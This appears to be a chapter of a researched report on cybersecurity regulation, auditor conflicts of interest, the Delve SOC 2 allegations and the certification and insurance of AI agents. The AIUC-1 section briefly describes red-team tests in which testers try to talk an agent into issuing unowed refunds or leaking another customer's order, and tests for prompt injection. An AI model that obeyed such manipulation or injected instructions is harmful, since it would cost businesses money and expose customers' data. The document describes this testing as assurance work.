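The EU's Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive, which member states had to apply from 2018, covers services such as energy, transport, water and health care. Operators must take appropriate security measures and report serious incidents. Few customers of a water company can leave after an attack, unlike those of a bank or a shop, so market pressure on it was weak.

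A 2020 survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covered 251 organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, and about four in five said the directive had improved their security. The British government reviewed its version of the rules in 2020 and 2022 and both times concluded that operators had improved their security partly because of them. These evaluations rest largely on what the regulated firms reported, and nobody measured how they would have behaved without the rules. ENISA also found that European organisations spent 41% less on security than their American counterparts, many of which faced no equivalent law. The directive may have narrowed that gap without closing it.

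The directive left each country to decide who counted as an essential operator. When the Commission compared the results in 2019, one country had identified 20 operators and another 10,897. British operators had to report only incidents that disrupted the service badly enough, so the incident figures might have missed an intruder who spent months inside a power company's network without switching anything off. The EU has since replaced the directive with a broader one, NIS2, and the British government introduced a bill in November 2025 to widen its own rules.

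### Why software makers escaped liability

A car maker that sells faulty brakes must generally compensate the people they injure, but a software company whose faulty code lets in a hacker has usually owed its customers at most a refund. The main reason is the licence that customers accept before using the program. Licences typically supply the software "as is" and cap the vendor's liability, and American courts generally enforce those terms. Mortenson, a building contractor, blamed faulty software from Timberline for a bid that was $1.95 million too low, but in 2000 the supreme court of Washington state held that the licence limited its claim to the price of the software.

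People who had no contract with the vendor fared little better in court. American courts rarely award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and most losses from hacking are financial. A victim must also show which flaw the criminal used, and the vendor can blame the criminal or a customer who failed to install an update.

Few software buyers have obtained a right to full compensation or a guaranteed period of security updates, though in theory they could have negotiated for them. Most cannot inspect the code or tell secure software from insecure software, so they have little reason to pay extra for a promise of security. Without that premium, vendors gain more by releasing products early than by testing them longer. Large customers have sometimes won higher liability caps, and some security companies have offered warranties. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, head of security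 at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published an open letter urging software suppliers to put security ahead of new features, which suggests that even JPMorgan could not get this through its contracts.

In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the White House proposed a law to stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability by contract. Congress has not passed one.

### Rules for products

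The case for regulating cheap connected devices is that their weak security harms people who neither make nor own them. In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet cameras, routers and similar devices by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's websites with traffic. Owners often noticed nothing, so neither they nor the manufacturers had much reason to fix the problem.

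Before legislating, the British government published a voluntary code in 2018 with 13 guidelines. The first called for no default passwords, and the second for a public contact through which outsiders could report flaws. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than 10% of the device makers it checked had a policy for receiving such reports in 2018, and only about 27% in 2022. The government had announced by then that it would legislate, so part of that growth may have been early compliance.

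The product security rules in the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers of consumer connected devices may not ship them with a universal default or easily guessed password, must publish a contact for reporting flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The password ban is unusually easy to enforce, because an inspector can buy a camera and check its password. The duty on updates is weaker, since a manufacturer can comply by stating a very short period. Ten of the 13 guidelines in the government's 2018 code of practice remain voluntary.

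The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties apply, products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Manufacturers will assess most products themselves, but some riskier kinds need an outside check, often by a private body, so the law creates a new market for private assurance.

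The new Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it has happened. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Failing to supply security updates can make a product defective. A licence can't exclude this liability. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files. A company that loses a week's trade because of insecure software must still rely on its contract.

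### The case against statute

Legislation was slow. The last two states passed breach laws fifteen years after California did, and Congress never passed a general one. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, more than five years before its main duties will apply. Cyber insurers, by contrast, began demanding multi-factor authentication within about two years of their ransomware losses. Even with a deadline of October 2024, 23 of the 27 EU member states failed to fully adopt NIS2 on time.

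Firms can also comply without becoming safer. The French and Spanish officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied filled in forms, and much of what the public sees of European privacy rules is banners asking people to accept cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. An open-ended duty such as Article 32 reduces this problem more than a checklist, but it leaves honest firms unsure what is enough and gives regulators more to argue about in court.

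Laws cover the problem that lawmakers had in mind. State breach laws deal with personal data, so they often did not require a firm to notify anyone when it lost its designs or had its factory shut down.

Enforcement varies even where the text is nearly the same. Britain has kept almost all of the GDPR since leaving the EU, yet its regulator had imposed only £65 million in fines by January 2026, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*, while the Irish authority had imposed more than €4 billion. Much of the difference arises because Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several of the largest technology companies. Fines are a crude measure of enforcement, because a regulator can also change a firm's behaviour through advice or orders. But British firms deciding how much to spend on security have had less reason to fear fines than the maximum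 penalties suggest.

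## Can auditors be trusted when the audited firm pays them?

Lawmakers and private buyers now both rely on auditors hired by the firms they audit, as with SOC 2 reports and many of the third-party assessments under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Little of the research on how well this works is about computer security. The best studies cover privacy seals, car emissions tests, bond ratings and audits of textile factories.

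### Why a strict checker loses clients

The people who rely on an audit report, usually customers, banks or regulators, want the audit to be strict. The firm that pays for the audit wants a favourable report quickly and at a low price, and if it doesn't get one, it can hire a different auditor next year.

An auditor paid by the firm it audits can profit from a false clean report. Suppose an auditor charges a client $20,000 a year, expects to keep it for five years, and would certainly lose it by issuing an unfavorable report. That report would cost the auditor $100,000 in fees. Suppose also that a false clean report would cost the auditor $2 million if exposed and nothing otherwise. The auditor would then gain on average from the false report whenever the chance of exposure was below 5%.

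Auditors can usually favor a client without lying, by testing a smaller sample, accepting a thin explanation or agreeing to leave an awkward system out of scope. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making at Harvard, and his colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they mean to. Leniency also cuts costs, because an auditor who already knows the report's conclusion can skip most of the work.

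The usual defence of client-paid auditors, that their signatures are worth money only while readers believe them, depends on readers being able to tell good audits from bad ones, which they seldom can. A break-in at a certified firm doesn't prove that its auditor was careless, as the argument over Heartland's card-security assessment showed. A large reputation does not always protect readers either. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts while earning $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen's collapse in 2002 surely frightened other accountants, but Enron's investors had already lost their money.

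### Seals, exhaust tests and bond ratings

In the 2000s, websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe to display a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). He took a list of sites that an internet provider's customers visited and looked up their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests such as entering a new email address on a site and counting the spam that followed. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

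The seal was therefore a mild warning sign. Sites that collect a lot of personal data may be both riskier and more likely to seek a privacy seal, which could explain part of this, but the gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. A better objection is that TRUSTe mainly checked whether a site followed its own privacy policy, and a site can send a lot of spam without breaking a policy that allows it. Either way, readers who took the seal to mean "safe" were misled. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more thoroughly, showed no such pattern, so a certifier paid by the firms it certifies is not always a bad one.

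In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual re-checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

Edelman could not observe whether strictness drove customers away. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel could, in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), because they had records of 28 million exhaust tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. Drivers must pass the test to keep their cars on the road, and the state sets the fee, so stations can't compete on price. Stations with more rivals nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Better-kept cars in areas with many stations could explain the higher pass rates, but not why customers whose cars failed left more readily when there were other stations nearby.

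Competition usually rewards a firm for giving customers what they want, and Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on this in their case for insurers. But in New York's vehicle emissions tests, the customers were drivers who wanted to pass, so competition could reward a testing firm for being lenient, at the expense of the people who breathe the exhaust.

Credit ratings allow a before-and-after comparison because the agencies changed who paid them. Investors paid for bond ratings until Moody's began charging the bonds' issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades. After Standard & Poor's switched, its grades rose to match Moody's. The increase came among bonds that promised larger fees or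 had lower credit quality, where the agency had the most to gain from a generous grade.

The consequences became serious in 2007 and 2008, when agencies had to downgrade huge numbers of securities built from risky American home loans. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two teams inside a single agency. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the business-minded team that had issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

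### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues went further than these studies by changing the auditors' incentives and measuring what happened. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where highly polluting plants had needed an outside audit every year since 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

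The scheme's rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

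The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse or replace its auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
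- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

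Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that could not dismiss them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. The firms knew how to measure pollution and did so when their income no longer depended on what they found.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1%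 of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The study can't show which part of the package mattered, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also argue that the parts needed one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor subject to re-checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors.

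A security audit is harder to double-check than a chimney reading. A second accountant could check the logs to see whether a firm closed departed employees' accounts within a day, but two competent accountants might disagree about whether its risk assessment was adequate. Gujarat's plants also had more to fear from an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A cloud vendor with a bad SOC 2 report risks losing only the customers who read it.

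The researchers took their findings to government agencies in India and to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

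In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused the compliance company Delve of selling fake compliance. Writing as DeepDelver, the group alleged in its first online post, *Delve*, that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and sent customers to audit firms that "rubber stamp reports". The group relied on a leaked internal spreadsheet and said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. The group also claimed that the supposedly American auditors were fronts for foreign firms that sold certificates.

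Delve denied the allegations. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes a longer reply, in which Delve said that its templates were only starting points and that customers had to review and finish their own documents. Delve said overlap was normal because most such platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It also said customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also used.

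The overlap argument is reasonable for the controls, since two small software companies on the same cloud host may well protect themselves in the same way and describe it in the same words. It is much weaker for test results and conclusions, which should depend on what the auditor found at each company. Settling the matter would require comparing the audit firms' working papers with the customers' systems, and nobody has published such a comparison.

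Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, has since said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve also removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarized TechCrunch's reporting. This suggests that some of the auditors in the network were not good enough, but it is not an admission that Delve fabricated reports.

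The ordinary conflict of interest gets worse when a platform recommends auditors. An auditor that fails a client normally risks only that client's fees, but one that gets most of its work through a platform promising speed risks losing all of that work if it is slow or strict. Delve's customers could choose another auditor, but a start-up that needs a report to close a sale has little reason to look for a stricter one.

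Delve's backers and customers reacted within weeks. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". LiteLLM, widely used open-source software for connecting to AI models, had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. In late March, attackers stole the maintainer's publishing credentials and released two versions with hidden malicious code, which were available for about 40 minutes. After the attack, the maintainer cut ties with Delve and said it would seek new certification through Vanta, a competitor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

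One victim of the attack was Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data for AI developers. Two people whose data Mercor held are suing it, LiteLLM's maintainer and Delve in a federal court in Texas, in a proposed class action amended on 5 April. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports from templates, and that the auditors' conclusions were written before customers had supplied any evidence. When ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case that month, no court had found any defendant liable.

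The plaintiffs will have trouble linking Delve to their losses. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so they must show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates. They must also show that an honest audit would have prevented the theft. A real audit might have led the maintainer to guard its publishing credentials better, but companies with real audits lose credentials too.

*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may also be legally liable. Delve clients that handle American health records, for example, could have broken federal privacy law while believing they complied, according to The Tech.

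The accountants' institute, the AICPA, warned in its magazine about promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports in February, a month before the Delve allegations. Journal of Accountancy's podcast *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026) reminded accountants that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. In May the institute responded to the allegations, without naming Delve, by issuing an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who examine other firms' work. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 work as a risk factor, because an unusually quick audit may have checked little.

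Peer reviewers who see warning signs should now examine several SOC 2 files, often about five, where one might have been enough before, and compare the reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work counts as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for outside checks, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). From 1 June, staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

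These steps target copied reports and could catch many of them. But reviewers also have a conflict of interest, because firms select their own. AICPA (2026), a guide to the programme, advises firms on what to ask when they do so. The institute does send experts to re-examine some reviewers' conclusions, which is the nearest thing in SOC 2 to Gujarat's re-checks. The Gujarat colleges went back to the factory, but the AICPA's experts look at the accountant's files, so a well-written file for an audit that never took place might satisfy them.

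### Which remedies work, and who can impose them

Assigning auditors to firms and paying them from a pooled fund has the best evidence, from Gujarat, though only in combination with re-checks. It requires someone with power over the whole market. Gujarat's regulator had that power because plants could not legally skip the audit, and the card networks could impose the arrangement by contract. Nobody has that power over SOC 2 audits, because a vendor can always offer customers other evidence, and accountants who agreed to share out clients would probably break competition law. Assigning SOC 2 auditors would therefore need a statute or a group of buyers large enough to insist on it.

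The US Senate backed such a statute for credit ratings in 2010, voting to have a board choose which agency rated certain complex securities. The final law ordered a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, never set up the board.

Making the reader of an audit pay for it requires no law. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. Factories that pay may differ from those that don't, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it agrees with the evidence from bond ratings. However, readers can share a report without paying for it. Economists often cite the photocopier as the reason rating agencies switched to charging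 bond issuers in the 1970s, and a cloud provider's ten thousand customers would each prefer that someone else paid. A few large banks could commission joint audits of the suppliers they all depend on. Insurers that send their own inspectors already pay for the inspections they use.

**Re-inspection** has evidence behind it from financial auditing as well as from Gujarat. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, including foreign auditors, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), used this difference in access to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. A private scheme can write re-inspection into its contracts,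 and a buyer can demand the right to repeat a few tests, but a public inspector needs a law to see an unwilling auditor's files.

Mandatory auditor rotation looks weak on its own, though three former heads of the SEC recommended it to Congress after Enron. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant when they were misreporting 29% of pollution readings. The limit may have failed to prevent this because a plant's next auditor also wanted repeat business, if not from that plant then from other clients.

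Auditor liability has had a disappointing test with credit rating agencies, which the Dodd-Frank Act made easier to sue in 2010. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that the agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information than before. The agencies protected themselves against lawsuits without becoming more accurate. They also refused to let bond issuers print ratings in certain legal documents, where they could have been liable for mistakes, and the SEC soon stopped requiring ratings there.

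The result may not carry over to SOC 2, because a rating forecasts the future and an audit report describes what the auditor checked. An auditor who never did the tests has a harder time blaming a wrong report on bad luck. But a customer who relies on a SOC 2 report usually has no contract with the accountant who signed it, and American courts have long limited such a customer's right to sue for negligence, as opposed to fraud. Auditors could accept that liability voluntarily but have little reason to, so a legislature or the courts would have to impose it.

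## What do buyers, certifiers and insurers now demand of AI agents?

Private checks changed what firms did in some of the older fields and achieved little in others. Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference:

- A party that can refuse business bears the loss.
- Losses happen often enough for people to learn which safeguards work.
- Somebody can check compliance cheaply.
- One certificate satisfies many buyers.

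The card networks could push American merchants to accept chip cards because counterfeit fraud was frequent, member banks bore its cost, and the networks could easily tell whether a payment used a chip. A vendor could use one SOC 2 report to answer security questions from thousands of customers. Cyber insurers in the 2010s covered their customers' losses, but they had little data and relied on questionnaires.

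A pattern is easy to find in so few cases after the fact. AI agents are a better test of the four conditions because the market for checking them has only begun to form.

### How a vendor earns an AIUC-1 certificate

The most prominent certificate for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Cristian Trout. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2.

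Suppose a company sells a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, and wants AIUC-1 certification. It first decides which agent to submit. Firms with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

The agent must then meet a list of requirements. AIUC reprinted the July 2026 version in its *Response to Consultation*, filed with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The list has 51 requirements in force: 15 on accountability (such as keeping logs and naming who approves changes), 12 on safety, 10 on security, eight on data and privacy, four on reliability and two on harm to society. An important one for the refund agent limits its use of tools. The vendor should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log what it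 does. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

AIUC's staff compare the vendor's safeguards with the list and help the vendor close the gaps. Then they attack the agent, for example by trying to talk it into paying a refund that isn't owed or revealing another customer's order. They also test for invented answers, harmful advice and prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent reads.

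An outside auditor accredited by AIUC next examines policies, system settings and logs. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI (through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) and the accounting firm Sensiba now advertise the same work. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

To meet the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, outside testers must repeat six kinds of test at least every three months, and the auditor returns each year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

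AIUC's launch statement offered liability cover to vendors and their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). Kvist told Goldman that agents with good audit results could get better terms, much as drivers get a discount for having airbags. If AI insurers cut premiums by at most a quarter, as cyber insurers did, vendors will pay for the certificate mainly to win sales.

### Who has certified, and what the tests can show

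In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy tied to AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from wrong answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* lists Cursor, a widely used coding assistant, as another certificate holder. Smaller vendors have joined too, including Alpharun, which sells AI sales coaching to insurers, banks and health care firms and has an AIUC-1 entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025).

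ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement does not give the number they failed. Spread evenly, the tests come to about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed 417 independent tests without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about seven in 1,000 similar ones. An attacker can make thousands of attempts and invent attacks the testers did not think of.

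AIUC-1 nevertheless makes compliance easier to check than most older schemes do. Software can run thousands of attacks on an agent, and the tester sees what the agent does, whereas a SOC 2 accountant mostly examines records of what people did. But an auditor who finishes in four weeks can't see whether staff follow the controls month after month, as the accountant in a Type 2 SOC 2 examination can. The quarterly retests fill part of that gap, but they test only the agent.

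Agents also change faster than servers. A vendor can replace its agent's model in a day, and the new model may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted. AIUC advised the FSB that banks should reassess an agent after its model, instructions, tools or permissions change. AIUC-1 itself requires vendors to record who approved such changes, but the next outside test may be nearly three months away.

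### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, so the usual conflict of interest in audits remains. The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating agencies that bond issuers paid before 2008. AIUC's position is more awkward in one respect, because it also helps vendors prepare for the tests it runs.

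AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents, so it would lose money if it certified them too leniently. One founder, Rajiv Dattani, discussed the insurance on a podcast, Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, whose notes say the tester has "skin in the game". This argument has some merit, because a SOC 2 auditor who misses a weak control normally loses nothing when the client is hacked.

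The strength of AIUC's incentive to certify carefully depends on what share of a claim it would pay. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, according to TBPN Digest, and the podcast notes mention Lloyd's of London. If those insurers pay the claims, a bad certificate would mainly lose AIUC future business, unless it keeps part of the risk. AIUC also has no claims to pay for a vendor that gets the certificate but buys no insurance. Claims may also come years after the fees, and by then a fast-growing start-up could have certified many agents.

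The insurers who would pay claims have the best reason to check AIUC's work. They could hire someone else to repeat a random sample of its tests, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. AIUC's description of its certification process includes no such check. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

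According to Bramwell, AIUC and the AICPA call their joint certification, announced in October 2026, the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Buyers already know the AICPA from SOC 2. If it extended its peer reviews to this work, someone other than AIUC would check AIUC's auditors. But the AICPA now has its own interest in seeing the certificate sell, and its peer reviewers have only just begun to look harder for copied SOC 2 reports.

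### Will one certificate satisfy many buyers?

The main alternative to AIUC-1 is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. It applies the method of ISO/IEC 27001 to a firm's use of AI and uses the same system of accredited certifiers. BSI, for example, holds accreditations from American, Dutch and British bodies for this work, whereas AIUC itself accredits AIUC-1 auditors.

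An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company governs all its AI, but the standard does not require anyone to test a particular agent by attacking it. A company could therefore hold the certificate and still sell an agent that a persistent customer can talk into a refund. A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate could have one well-tested agent and little control over the rest of its products. Schellman sells audits for each, but its advice that firms get both certificates, starting with whichever fits their existing safeguards, is reasonable.

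Neither certificate shows that an agent is safe where a buyer uses it. If the refund agent passed its tests with a limit of $100 per refund, a retailer could still raise the limit to $10,000 and connect the agent to its payroll. AIUC made the same point to the FSB, proposing wording under which providers' certificates do "not by themselves demonstrate" that a bank has properly configured and controlled its own use of the product. ElevenLabs, whose customers have built more than three million voice agents, says that agents on its platform start "up to 75% of the way" to certification, which leaves the customer to do the rest.

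AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows are in scope. SOC 2 had the same weakness but spread anyway, because a report with gaps still saved buyers some work. AIUC-1 could spread the same way without replacing buyers' own checks.

### Who pays when an agent fails?

In most cases the buyer pays for the losses an AI agent causes. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the amount it paid in the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer similar terms, according to CSIS. Under such terms, a company that spends $200,000 a year on a model and loses $5 million through the model's errors could recover at most $200,000. The big providers protect customers against copyright and similar claims, but not against claims over injuries, discrimination, defamation or an agent's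 unauthorised actions.

The buyer also answers to its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award was only CAD 812, but the ruling showed that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers.

Buyers therefore bear much of the loss, and many of them can refuse to buy. A bank choosing among a dozen customer-service agents can reject vendors that lack a certificate. It has far less power over the company that makes the underlying model. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept terms from model providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they would otherwise have to do without the best models. Market pressure should therefore be strongest on the start-ups that build agents and much weaker on the handful of developers whose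 models those agents run on.

There is little evidence of what buyers demand. Schellman, which profits from such demand, says buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they evaluate vendors. Zeltser more cautiously writes that the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 "would be buyers asking for it", and then gives reasons to seek it without that demand. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many buyers require any certificate for agents.

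The best survey, by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, questioned 600 corporate insurance buyers in six large economies. CSIS reports that more than 90% saw a need for AI-specific cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These figures may overstate demand, because people often don't pay what they say they will and the survey's sponsor represents insurers. The survey also did not measure whether these companies require their own AI suppliers to carry insurance.

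Bank supervisors may become a stronger source of demand. In June 2026 the FSB published draft practices for financial firms' use of AI. According to AIUC's summary, they cover limits on which tools an agent can use, controls on its transactions, points where a human must approve, off switches and monitoring of individual actions. They also discuss rights to audit suppliers, audits shared by several banks, and certificates. The FSB cannot make law, but its members include the authorities that supervise banks. A bank that asks an agent vendor for a test report may be preparing for its next supervisory visit, much as listed companies asked payroll contractors for SAS 70 reports after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

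### Most insurers are preparing to withdraw

Until recently, few business insurance policies mentioned AI, and insurers generally accepted that those policies covered it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the hacking losses that insurers had never priced but found in their ordinary policies 20 years ago. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI.

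In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The broadest removes coverage for all three kinds of loss if they arise out of generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The second excludes only defamation and similar claims, and the third applies to products and finished work. The exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create text, images, sound, video or code, so they would apply to most agents.

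Some insurers want to go further. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer might refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved.

According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state insurance commissioners approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. CSIS takes the approval figure from The Information, a technology news site. One insurance group can file many requests through its subsidiaries, and approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show that it does. AIG, for example, obtained the option but says it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. Policies usually run for a year, so this will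 become clear as firms renew.

The standard exclusions also don't apply to many of the losses that agents are likely to cause. A leaked customer list would normally fall under a cyber policy, and costly bad advice under professional liability cover. CSIS says that separate cyber policies still cover privacy breaches involving AI. But on 10 July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agents. Cyber policies may also fail to cover losses caused by agents if they cover only the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor.

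CSIS concludes that insurers have become the most important de facto regulator of AI in American business, and that they regulate by withdrawing coverage. That conclusion is premature while most policies still cover AI. Excluding AI from a policy leaves the whole loss with the firm, which may discourage some companies from using agents and gives solvent firms more reason to be careful. But an insurer that excludes AI doesn't tell firms which safeguards to adopt or inspect their agents, so it can't set a standard for the firms that still use them.

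### The small market for specialist cover

A few insurers offer conditional cover, which is closer to what Ben-Shahar and Logue had in mind. Munich Re agrees a level of accuracy with the customer and pays if the AI system falls short. After evaluating an AI tool that screens mortgage applications, it insured the tool. Armilla AI, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, covers wrong answers, poor performance and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters now ask applicants set questions about how they govern AI before offering cover. CFC, another insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June 2026.

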